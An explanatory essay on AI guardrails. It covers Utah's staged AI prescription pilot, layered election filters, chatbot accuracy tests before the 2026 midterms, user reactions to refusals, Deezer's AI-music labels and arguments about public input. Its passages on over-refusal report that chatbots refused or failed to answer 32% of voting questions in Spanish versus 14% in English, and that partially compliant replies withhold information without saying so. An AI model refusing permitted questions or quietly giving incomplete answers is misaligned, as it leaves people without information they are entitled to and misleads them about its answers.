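Companies can pause development despite competition. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and put its largest planned run on hold. Such caution is expensive. The new monitoring alone adds about 20% in computing costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Both pauses followed serious incidents or warnings. It is less clear whether a company would pause for a slow increase in loneliness or unemployment, which no monitoring system would flag.

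### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

Utah's pilot has more explicit stages than any of these releases, and a public authority must approve each step. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began offering an app in which an AI examines adults with acne and issues a first prescription without a doctor's appointment. Patients answer a medical questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The AI may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and the pilot covers only mild to moderate acne. Doctors handle severe or complex cases (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

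State law normally requires a licence to practise medicine, but Utah has an office that can relax such rules for one product for a limited time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows a company's AI to prescribe for twelve months, after which it must stop unless the state extends the agreement. Under the agreement, this permission is not an endorsement, and the company cannot disclaim liability for harm that the AI's outputs cause.

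ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
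3. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passes on to a doctor.

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser put the second stage at about 500 further patients rather than 400.

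#### What error rate each stage could detect

If a fraction p of prescriptions contain a certain error and doctors review n prescriptions, the chance of finding the error at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming the doctors recognise it. With 100 reviews, that chance is 63% for an error that occurs once in 100 prescriptions and 10% for one that occurs once in 1,000.

If doctors find no errors in 100 cases, the same formula shows that the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, because an AI with that rate would make no errors in 100 cases about one time in twenty. The table applies this calculation to each stage, assuming 400 patients in the second and 1,000 AI prescriptions a month in the third.

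| Stage | Cases reviewed | Highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible | Chance of finding a 1-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 400 | 0.7% | 33% |
| 3 | 100 a month | 3% from one month's sample | 10% a month |

Requiring no serious adverse events is a weaker test in the first stage than it looks. Two doctors stop bad prescriptions before patients receive them, so a month without injuries shows only that the AI and the doctors are safe together. Only the second stage tests the AI prescribing unsupervised, and a doctor might not see a mistake then until a week after the patient has the treatment.

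The 95% agreement target tests the AI more directly, but 100 patients are too few to measure agreement precisely. An AI that doctors would overrule 8% of the time still has about an 18% chance of passing, because the target allows up to five disagreements. One that doctors would overrule 5% of the time, which just meets the standard, has a 38% chance of failing. The target also counts a disagreement over a slightly stronger cream the same as one over whether the rash is acne at all.

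In the third stage, the random sample can reveal a broad decline, such as a rise in errors from 2% to 10% after a software update, but it will miss nine out of ten individual mistakes. The review of every reported side effect and the weekly check-ins with patients catch some of these, but neither helps a misdiagnosed patient who notices nothing wrong.

The company says it tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. A test that large could detect much rarer misreadings of photographs, if independent doctors judged the results. It can't show whether real patients will leave a pregnancy or an allergy out of the questionnaire, but the live stages might.

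Whether this is enough depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Mild acne is a sensible starting point, because most mistakes will cause irritation or wasted money. The same numbers would be inadequate for a drug that kills one patient in 1,000 when wrongly prescribed, because the AI would probably reach the third stage without a death.

Some doctors and consumer advocates object to the design of such pilots. In an earlier one, Doctronic's AI began renewing existing prescriptions for chronic conditions in January 2026. In an April letter, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending that pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The director of the AI office says members of the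 board helped develop the acne pilot.

*Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, objects that these pilots begin with doctors reviewing cases and then let human review become "episodic rather than continuous". That accurately describes the acne pilot, whose third stage could begin after 12 weeks and last for the remaining 40. But reviewing every prescription forever would remove much of the saving in doctors' time that makes the AI attractive. The better objection is that doctors start reviewing only a sample after 500 patients, when the evidence rules out only fairly common errors.

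### Effects that appear only at scale

A few hundred uses provide some information about errors, because each error happens in a single use. They provide little about job loss, because employers will change how many people they hire only once they trust a system with most of the work. No clinic will dismiss a dermatologist because of a pilot with 500 patients. The first stage in Utah even adds work for doctors, since two of them check a prescription that one would normally write.

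Dependence develops slowly as well as on a large scale. If most acne patients used an AI for ten years, new doctors might see too few ordinary cases to learn from, and patients might lose the habit of consulting a person. Neither change could show up in 12 weeks. The state also isn't looking for them, at least in the monthly reports. The director of its AI office told KSL that these cover "things like the number of patients" served and any outcomes observed.

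In 2019, OpenAI hoped that delaying the full release of GPT-2 would give the public time to learn to trust text a little less. The studies between releases measured whether readers believed GPT-2's output but not whether the public was becoming more sceptical, so nobody could tell whether the nine-month delay had been long enough.

Staging a release by district could reveal more. A state could give an AI tutor to every school in some randomly chosen districts, then spend several years comparing teacher hiring and pupils' unaided work there with the same measures in the remaining districts. That would detect local job losses and some loss of skills, but not a national decline in the number of people who train as teachers. It would also take far longer than the nine months OpenAI spent on GPT-2's staged release, and rivals would be selling similar tutors everywhere else in the meantime.

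Replacing teachers with an AI tutor would also be harder to reverse than Utah's acne pilot. Utah can end the pilot and send a few hundred patients back to doctors. A school district that had dismissed half its teachers could switch off the tutor in a day, but it might need years to replace the teachers.

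## Studies of guardrails in use

After the 500th patient in Utah's acne pilot, doctors see only a sample of cases. Most of the protection must then come from limits on the product, such as the rule that the AI may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin. Chatbots and image generators with millions of users depend even more on such guardrails. Most guardrails check one request at a time, so they work better against harms that happen in a single conversation than against effects on elections or livelihoods that build up over millions of conversations.

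### One request and eight layers of guardrails

A teacher preparing a lesson on voter suppression might ask ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a polling station with a sign saying voting is cancelled. Someone who wants to keep people at home on election day could type the same words. The steps below are those of a typical product, and the details of OpenAI's current practice come from its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

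1. Usage policy: OpenAI forbids using its tools to interfere with elections, discourage voting or deceive people about the origin of AI content. The policy blocks nothing by itself, but it defines what the other layers should look for and gives the company grounds to close an account.
2. Age or identity check: some products reserve certain functions for adults or for people who have proved who they are. OpenAI gives verified users access to advanced models for cyber defence, and has offered this access to makers of voting systems. A picture of a polling station would not normally require a check.
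3. Input filter: a separate program scores the request for signs of a banned purpose before the main model processes it. A request for fake closure notices for a named town would probably stop here, and the teacher's probably would not.
4. Trained refusal: developers train the model to decline some requests that get past the filter, or to offer a safer version.
5. Output filter: another program checks the finished picture, because an innocent request can produce a harmful result. OpenAI also has a remedy between allowing and blocking, which is to turn images of election interference into cartoon-like illustrations. The teacher gets a usable picture that few people would mistake for a news photograph.
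6. Label: OpenAI adds an invisible watermark, which can survive a screenshot, and metadata, which can hold more information about where the image came from.
7. Human review: staff examine cases that the automatic checks flag or cannot settle.
8. Later monitoring: OpenAI's investigators look for patterns of misuse, including coordinated deception, and the company can restrict or end a user's access.

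The trained refusal is the only one of these layers that is part of the model. The others belong to the system around it, so a business that builds its own app on the same model may get only the trained refusal.

Only the label and the monitoring work beyond a single conversation. This matters for OpenAI's rules on political campaigns, which let campaigns use ChatGPT for everyday writing and translation but prohibit anyone from using it to mass-produce messages for or against a candidate. A filter that checks one request at a time can't distinguish the first leaflet from the ten-thousandth, so the company can enforce this rule only by monitoring accounts over time.

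### The two errors every filter makes

Filters can miss harmful requests and block harmless ones. Most filters score each request, and the developer chooses the score above which the product blocks it. A lower threshold blocks more requests from people who want to suppress votes, but it also blocks more harmless requests from teachers.

The rarer a filter's targets are, the larger the share of its alarms that are false, as with the GPT-2 detector, and harmful requests are very rare. In *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude from a single week and found requests that broke its election rules in about 0.002% of them, or 20 in a million. Consider a hypothetical filter that catches 95% of these requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations with one request each, it would stop 19 of the 20 violations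 and about 10,000 harmless requests, so only one block in about 530 would be correct. For half the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly stop no more than one harmless request in about 53,000.

The 0.002% figure is uncertain because it represents about five conversations in a sample of 250,000. The true share could plausibly be a third of that or twice as much. The count also excludes any violations that Anthropic's analysis missed.

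Adding a second filter reduces one type of error but increases the other. The next table assumes that both filters have the error rates above and make mistakes independently.

| Rule for blocking | Violations missed, of 20 | Harmless requests blocked, per million |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 1 | 10,000 |
| Two filters, block if either objects | 0.05 | 19,900 |
| Two filters, block only if both object | 2 | 100 |

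In practice, a request that one filter misreads is often hard for the other to classify too, so adding a second filter changes the results less than the table suggests. The last row also shows why human review comes late in the sequence. Staff can't read a million conversations, but they might manage the 10,000 that a first filter flags, and they can release most of the harmless ones.

Choosing between the two errors takes moral as well as technical judgement, because someone has to decide how many teachers it is acceptable to block in order to stop one vote suppressor. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, argue that, under the EU's AI Act, a company's safety engineers and managers shouldn't make such judgements alone, but should investigate which risks society as a whole finds acceptable.

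### Chatbots' answers to American voters

Before the 2024 American election, AI developers leaned towards blocking election questions. Google said it would restrict the kinds its chatbot answered, and Anthropic tested a pop-up that sent Claude's users to a voting information website, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. By September 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were becoming less restrictive about questions on the midterms, as Nix (2026) reported in *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help*. This change meant that more voters could get answers, including wrong ones.

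The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. The nonprofit's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) covers more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races. The researchers took common questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions.

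In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. In 5.9%, the mistake could have caused someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude's answers on voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

The test also measured nearly the opposite error. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the researchers asked some questions in both English and Spanish. In English, 14% of the responses about voting were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 32% for the same questions in Spanish.

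These figures measure two ways a product can fail a voter who asks a reasonable question, by giving a wrong answer or by giving none. They are not strictly a filter's error rates, because a wrong deadline usually means that the model lacked current information, not that a filter missed a harmful request, and the 14% and 32% include technical faults as well as refusals.

A second test, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) by ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, found a similar rate of mistakes. Of the answers to general questions in English, 12% were inaccurate or outdated, and another 16% were incomplete or unclear. Two answers from Meta's Muse Spark gave Election Day as 4 November, a day late. ISD considers all of the 12% potentially misleading, while Innovating for the Public Good classed fewer than half of its wrong answers that way. The share of wrong answers is therefore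 better established than the share that could cause someone to lose their vote.

#### Safeguards in the app and in the developer interface

Anthropic disputed Claude's result in an NPR story by McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a company spokesperson said that the researchers had collected part of their data through an API, which lets other software use the model. Some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found Claude's answers through the API and on the web comparable.

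If Anthropic is right, people who ask about voting through another company's app may get less protection than people who use Claude directly. If the nonprofit is right, the safeguards on the web did little to prevent this kind of mistake.

Anthropic and Meta had earlier told Proof News that they didn't extend their chatbots' election safeguards to their APIs. Some safeguards, such as pop-ups, would be hard to extend because the developer controls the screen. In its latest change, shortly before the midterms, Anthropic updated the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve answers to people who ask for voting advice, but such instructions don't automatically apply in other companies' apps either.

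#### Effects on an election

Claude gave voter registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. A chatbot can repeat the same error to everyone in the district who asks, so it can harm many voters. A filter for malicious requests would not stop such answers, because neither the question nor the answer looks harmful.

The language gap is also hard to see in a single conversation. Researchers found it only because they asked the same questions in both languages and compared the totals. One refusal in Spanish is a small nuisance to the person who gets it, but the product could make voting harder for Spanish speakers as a group if they get no answer more than twice as often as English speakers.

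NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates in New York races. All five declined at first, but four later gave lists of candidates to both a liberal and a conservative voter. Each list may have suited the voter who asked for it, but the effect of such lists on an election depends on how many people get them and whether they lean in one direction.

Anthropic found that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of its US conversations during the week it analysed. In *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), Anthropic adds that people were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures, where voters have fewer other sources to check the advice against. On Election Day, more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, about ten times the share in the earlier sample. Figures from an ordinary week therefore understate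 how much a chatbot's mistakes could matter on Election Day. Anthropic reports that misuse remained rare, but most of the mistakes in these tests didn't involve misuse.

OpenAI connected ChatGPT to information on registration, deadlines and polling places that the nonprofit Democracy Works compiles with election officials. A better source should help a chatbot both give fewer wrong answers and refuse less often. OpenAI announced on 20 October that the connection was live across the United States, so ChatGPT's error rate of one in ten may include answers from before it went live.

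Both tests measured answers but not how those answers affected voters. Nobody knows how many voters acted on a wrong answer or checked it against an official website first. A developer could therefore publish a very low error rate without knowing whether its product had raised or lowered turnout.

### How users react to a refusal

Most Americans and Germans want AI companies to limit unsafe output, but they may feel differently when the limit applies to their own request. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how the reason for a request and the style of the reply affect users' reactions. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific. Each used four simulated chatbots, one for each type of risk: offensive language, dangerous or sensitive topics, false information and privacy.

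Participants put two questions to each chatbot, and the researchers assigned the motives for asking, one harmless and the other malicious. For example, a participant who asked for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a light-hearted book, or someone looking for material to offend people with. The questions sounded neutral. Each participant asked eight questions, and together they rated 3,840 replies.

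GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, in five styles:

| Style | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | A short no |
| Refusal with explanation | A no and the reason for it |
| Redirection | A no and an offer of related, safer information |
| Partial compliance | General information without usable detail, and no mention that anything is missing |
| Full compliance | A complete answer |

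Each chatbot fully answered one of its two questions and responded to the other with one of the four kinds of refusal. Sometimes it refused the malicious question, as a developer would want, and sometimes the harmless one. Participants then rated the reply on seven-point scales for helpfulness, satisfaction, frustration, ethical appropriateness and other qualities.

Motive alone had a negligible effect on these ratings, while the reply had a much larger one. Every kind of refusal scored worse than a full answer, and direct refusals scored worst. Partial compliance lowered the positive ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal, and the other two styles fell in between. Because the researchers assigned the styles to participants, this is good evidence that style caused the difference.

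Zheng and colleagues put more weight on their finding that the best predictor of the ratings was how well a reply matched the user's expectations. This is weaker evidence because the same people rated both the match and their satisfaction immediately after each reply. Someone who likes an answer will probably also say it was what they expected.

Motive did affect how participants reacted to a refusal. Those asked to imagine a malicious motive reacted more negatively than those given a harmless one, although one might expect an innocent person to resent a refusal more. Perhaps participants with a malicious role judged the reply mainly by whether it served their imagined aim. The researchers couldn't confirm that everyone stuck to their role. A parent with an urgent question about a child's medicine might also resent a mistaken refusal far more than a participant who is only pretending to need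 an answer.

Participants also preferred full answers when they were assigned a malicious motive, so user satisfaction can't show whether a guardrail works. The people whom the offensive jokes would hurt did not give ratings. A guardrail that protects others will often annoy the user it restricts, and a company that adjusts its refusals to please users could weaken that protection without noticing.

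Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a general approach to refusing. That would be a mistake for some questions, because the user doesn't learn that the chatbot has withheld information. A voter who asks which documents to bring to the polls and gets a pleasant, vague reply may not look any further. ISD would count that reply as incomplete. A plain refusal with a link to the election office would score lower on user satisfaction but would be more useful.

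The nine language models in the study used partial compliance less often than the other kinds of refusal. Reward models, which score answers during training, often ranked it last. The researchers see this as a conflict with what users want, but vagueness is a fault in most answers, so the low scores may be partly justified.

### Deezer's limits on AI music

Deezer, a music streaming service based in Paris, uses guardrails to limit AI music's effect on musicians as a profession. In the company's latest survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 69% said that fully AI-generated music threatens musicians' livelihoods, and 80% wanted labels on AI music (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). Deezer doesn't make the music, so its guardrails control how far the music spreads, whereas most chatbot guardrails control what the AI produces.

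Deezer's software analyses uploaded tracks for signs that an AI generated them. The company has labelled the tracks it detects since June 2025, and it keeps them out of automatic recommendations and editorial playlists. If it finds that streams of any track are fake, it pays no royalties for those streams. A switch that removes AI music from search results is due before the end of 2026.

Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer now receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days, but that they account for only 1% to 3% of streams. Up to 85% of the streams these tracks received in 2025 were fraudulent. If the same is true now, real listening to them could be as low as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

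These figures are consistent with the guardrails working, but they don't prove it. Listeners play a lot of older music, so new tracks of any kind would make up a smaller share of streams than of uploads. A better comparison would be between AI tracks and tracks by unknown human musicians uploaded on the same day. Deezer also introduced its measures for everyone, so there is no comparison group to show how much AI music people would have played without them.

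The guardrails haven't stopped uploads of AI music to Deezer. Michigan Public (2025) reported nearly 30,000 AI tracks a day in August 2025, up from about 10,000 early that year. The number had reached 75,000 by April 2026, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). This is unsurprising because an uploader can send the same track to other services, and Deezer says it is still the only platform that explicitly labels AI music.

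Detecting AI tracks is easier than filtering election content because AI tracks are so common. The illustrative filter described earlier catches 95% of its targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. On a day with 90,000 AI tracks and 90,000 human ones, it would correctly label 85,500 AI tracks and wrongly label 900 human ones. About 99% of its labels would be right, compared with one block in 530 for the election filter. The mistakes would still be serious for the musicians behind those 900 tracks, who would lose recommendations and might struggle to prove they had played the music themselves.

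The detector also misses some AI music. In 2025, it could recognise only songs from certain generators, though Deezer says it has since made progress on detecting music from generators outside the detector's training data. Deezer labels only fully AI-generated tracks, but the 80% who want labels also want them on AI-assisted music.

Labels seem to meet a need for information. In a blind test for Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% of people couldn't tell AI songs from a human one. In 2026, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer found at least one such track in the libraries of nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined from other services in October. Many listeners are probably wrong about what they play, although the two figures describe different people and one track in a large library is easy to overlook.

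The rules on recommendations and fraud do more to protect musicians' incomes than labels alone, since listeners can see a label and play the track anyway. Streaming services commonly divide a pool of money according to streams, so every fake stream takes a little money from everyone else. No musician could notice this loss from a single stream, but Deezer can detect it because it sees activity across the whole platform.

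These rules protect only income from Deezer. A study by the authors' rights organisation CISAC, in which Deezer took part, estimated that nearly a quarter of music creators' revenue could be at risk by 2028. Some of the competition from AI music will happen outside streaming services. If a company uses an AI-generated tune in an advertisement instead of hiring a composer, the composer loses the job, and Deezer has nothing to label and no royalties to withhold.

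## The argument from public concern to guardrails, and its objections

Many people who ask for guardrails have in mind harms like a composer losing an advertising job to an AI, and the music streaming service Deezer can't help that composer. Mun and colleagues concluded from their survey that AI with significant social implications needs guardrails. Surveys can support only some of the steps from people's objections to that conclusion.

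### The argument in five steps

1. People judge some uses of AI unacceptable because of the effects they expect on society.
2. Those judgements should carry weight, either because people know something about the harms or because those whom a use affects deserve a say in it.
3. Guardrails can reduce the effects people object to, or give people more control over them.
4. The guardrails do more good than harm.
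5. So developers or governments should adopt them.

People who make this argument often leave out step 4, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. A guardrail might prevent only a little harm while keeping a useful tool from many people.

Steps 1 and 3 are factual. The surveys support step 1 with some qualifications, since people also mention social impact when they approve of a use, and some may have come up with their reasons after making up their minds. Step 2 is moral, although it depends partly on how much people know, which is a factual question. Step 4 is partly factual and partly moral. Researchers can estimate how many patients a delay would harm, but weighing those patients against somebody's livelihood takes a moral judgement.

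The two reasons in step 2 can lead to different policies. If people's judgements matter because of what they know, a mistaken belief about a harm should count for little. Dreksler and colleagues argue in their review that surveys are especially valuable for monitoring effects on people and society that are hard to measure otherwise. For example, a parent may notice that a child has stopped asking friends for help with homework years before the change appears in statistics.

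If people's judgements matter because the use affects them, they don't have to be right to deserve a say, any more than voters do. The Ada Lovelace Institute takes this view in *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), a review of mainly British research, and holds that nobody can legitimately make decisions about AI without the views of the people it affects most. But in that case a national poll gives too much weight to people with little at stake. On police facial recognition, for example, the greater concern among Black people in Britain would matter more than the average for the whole public. The people affected also include those who would gain, such as a bedridden child whom an AI could teach. They can't all have a veto, so a right to a say has to mean something weaker.

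### Which measures address which concerns

Step 3 depends on the concern, so the table matches common concerns with the measures that fit them best. Most of the examples are laws that California adopted in September, as described in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

| Concern | Measure | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and bias | Testing, staged release, compensation for people harmed | Developers of clinical tools must take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias | Rare errors |
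| Misuse | Access limits, filters, identity checks | Gene synthesis companies must verify who their customers are | Downloaded models, wrongly blocked requests |
| Decisions nobody answers for | Human review, a right to appeal | Employers may not rely only on AI to discipline or dismiss someone | Reviewers who approve whatever the AI suggests |
| Over-reliance and lost skills | Rules that keep people in practice | Lawyers may not hand core legal work over to AI completely | Everyday use outside the professions |
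| Loss of human contact | A right to deal with a person | The right that most Americans wanted in the Johns Hopkins survey | The cost of keeping enough staff |
| Job loss | Labour policy, such as retraining, income support or limits on replacing staff | Employers must disclose when AI causes a mass layoff | The layoff itself |

Developers can build some of these guardrails into a product or its release. These work best against errors and misuse, because both happen when somebody uses the product. A developer can test whether a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses and close the account of a customer who asks about nerve gas, but cannot use filters or tests to stop a school from replacing its teachers with AI.

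Many objections to labour-replacement uses concern human contact or jobs. Most of the people who rejected the AI teacher in the 2025 survey said that its social impact could change their minds, and far fewer mentioned how well it worked. The British public's most common worry about robotic care assistants was that patients would lose human contact. In one study that the Ada Lovelace Institute reviewed, members of the British public felt that using care robots would show how little society thinks of carers and the elderly, a concern that making the robots safer would not address. The AI lawyer is an exception, because most people's conditions for that use concerned its performance, and testing could satisfy many of those conditions.

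Laws that protect workers from AI don't necessarily protect them from being replaced by it. Under California's new rules, a manager can't dismiss a telemarketer solely because an AI recommended it, but can still replace the whole call centre with an AI. The manager would have to disclose the reason for the layoffs.

The argument therefore goes wrong if "guardrails" changes meaning partway through. Someone worried about jobs, for example, may agree that guardrails can reduce AI's harms and end up supporting a content filter. The filter may be worth having, but concern about jobs doesn't justify it.

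### Opinion is not ethics

Critics can reject step 2 outright, because disapproval doesn't make something wrong. Most Americans once disapproved of marriage between Black and white people, and that was no reason to forbid it.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel offers one reply in a 2020 paper, which *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) discusses. Gabriel argues that the task is to find principles for AI that "are widely held to be fair", using a procedure that gives no party an arbitrary advantage, rather than to discover the true moral theory and program it into machines. People who disagree about the principles may still accept the result if they consider the procedure fair.

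This reply is good for rules that bind everyone and that reasonable people dispute, such as rules on whether a benefits office may use an AI interviewer. It is less convincing where a majority thinks it fair to treat a minority badly, because public judgement can't justify violating people's basic rights, though it can reasonably decide between options that respect them. A fair procedure also won't satisfy everyone with a fixed objection. Someone who believes that only a person should judge another person may be outvoted and still think the result is wrong.

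### People know little about AI

It would be unwise to expect information to make people's objections to AI go away, because better-informed people are more worried about some uses. In the British survey that the Ada Lovelace Institute cites, people with degrees and people who felt informed about technology were less likely to see benefits in facial recognition, targeted advertising and systems that decide who is eligible for welfare. Their political views may explain part of this, but the finding still weakens the case for informing people instead of restricting the technology, which assumes that they worry mainly because they don't understand it.

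How much public ignorance matters also depends on what people need to know. An engineer may know how often an AI interviewer misreads a form, but a claimant knows what happens to a family when the payments stop. Ignorance is a bigger problem when a verdict depends on a prediction, such as that children learn badly from a machine. A trial can test that prediction, and the result should count against a guardrail if children learn well and in favour of one if they learn badly.

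Some of the ignorance comes from how organisations use AI. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them and their rights. It also called the systems opaque, because it isn't clear why they produce their results. These findings are a reason to require disclosure, since it would be unfair to keep this information from people and then dismiss their concerns as uninformed.

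### People use what they say they fear

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one in seven people in the world. In the same month, most American adults told pollsters that AI was developing too fast. If people's use of AI is better evidence of their views than their answers to polls, perhaps they aren't as worried as they claim.

The figures conflict less than they seem to, because most of those users live outside the United States and many of the worried Americans may not be among them. But many people must both use AI and worry about it. Dreksler and colleagues point out that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into how they act.

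People can consistently use AI and want guardrails on it. A person can find a chatbot useful for writing letters and still object to an AI that decides parole. A student may wish that nobody used AI for essays but use it anyway, because refusing alone would mean lower marks and wouldn't stop anyone else. That student would benefit from a rule that applied to the whole class.

People also often have no choice about the uses they object to. A member of a citizens' council on biometric technology, quoted by the Ada Lovelace Institute, thought that using it to get your own money out of the bank was "pretty uncontroversial", but saw a different range of issues when the police use it to identify people in the street. The number of people who unlock a bank account with their face is very weak evidence of how many accept being watched.

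The objection has some force against broad restrictions. More than a billion people return to chatbots every week, presumably because they get something from them, and a ban would take that away. Heavy use is therefore evidence about the downsides in step 4, but it doesn't refute the concern in step 1.

### Guardrails delay benefits

A patient who dies while regulators are still testing a life-saving tool is harmed as much as one who dies because of a faulty tool. But deaths from delay are harder to see, because nobody can identify the patients the tool would have saved, so public pressure may favour too much delay.

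Whether a delay for more testing is worth it depends on numbers such as the probability of a hidden fault, which a regulator can't learn from public concern. Suppose that an AI that reads scans would save ten lives a month, so 30 people would die because of three more months of testing. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a hidden fault that would kill 500 people before anybody noticed, and that the tests would find it. The tests would save 50 lives on average, so the delay would be justified. If the chance of such a fault were only 5%, they would save 25, and it would be better to release the AI now.

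Delaying an AI telemarketer by the same three months would do very little harm. The objection is therefore strongest for uses with large and urgent benefits, which many of the disputed labour-replacement uses lack. An employer may save money by automating a job a year sooner, but lives seldom depend on those savings.

Some guardrails needn't delay anything. A hospital can introduce an AI and let patients ask for a nurse instead, and an employer can disclose the cause of a layoff without postponing a product. The burden of these guardrails is mainly extra staff and paperwork. The objection also applies when a guardrail wrongly blocks a request, since a chatbot that refuses to tell a voter the registration deadline denies that person a benefit altogether.

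### Reassurance can replace protection

A company can respond to public concern by reducing the harm or by reassuring people, which is often cheaper. A label, an ethics board or a public consultation may reassure people without changing what the AI does to them, and this would look like a success in an opinion poll.

The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that consulting people as a "tick-box exercise" puts the trustworthiness, legitimacy and effectiveness of decisions at risk. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI made a more substantial-sounding promise to give independent evaluators employee-like access to their systems. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, object that evaluators whom the companies engage, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, can't reassure a rival company or government. They compare the race to build powerful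 AI to a hunt in which everyone would do best by cooperating, but each hunter abandons the shared prey after losing trust in the others. Companies that would all like to slow down therefore need a check that they all trust.

The public is even less able than a rival company to examine an evaluator's work, so it has at least as much reason to ask who sets the thresholds. People also need a remedy when the protection fails. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that gaps in British law leave people harmed by AI without redress, and that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent the harm. A developer that has to pay for its mistakes has a reason to reduce them, whether or not the public is worried.

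This objection is a good reason for step 2 to specify why public concern matters. A reassuring advertisement would be as good as a safer product if concern mattered only because people are unhappy, but it achieves nothing if concern matters because people have noticed a harm or deserve some control.

### Guardrails impose a company's values

AI companies write most of the guardrails on their own chatbots, including the rules the models learn in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, examines the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic published in January 2026 to describe the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have. A much shorter 2023 version drew on sources including the United Nations' declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service. Millions of people who had no part in choosing Claude's values encounter them when they ask it for advice.

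Removing the guardrails wouldn't solve the problem, because a model with no written rules still gives answers shaped by the training its developer chose. A government could write the rules instead, but many people would trust it no more than a company. The public could also help write them. Polls are of limited use for this because, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, they give only broad indications of how people may judge different proposals. Companies and governments have therefore tried other methods.

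### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot that included them produced poor data. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is informed judgement, but they may still be affected by AI and have a claim to be heard.

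Participants submitted 1,127 statements. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant proposals, leaving 275. They then sorted voters into two groups with different opinions and scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. The cut-off score was about 0.72.

This method gives a minority some protection. Suppose the larger group contains 70% of voters, and 95% of that group supports a statement but only 50% of the smaller group does. About 82% of all voters agree, yet the score is 0.95 × 0.50, or about 0.48, and the statement fails. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74 and passes.

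About half the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions they tested, such as age and disability, and did about as well in language, mathematics and helpfulness. Its answers were two or three percentage points less representative of Americans' political opinions, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.

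The experiment showed that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but it had much less effect on Anthropic's products. Citing this research, the company added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, and seems to have left most of the rest unchanged.

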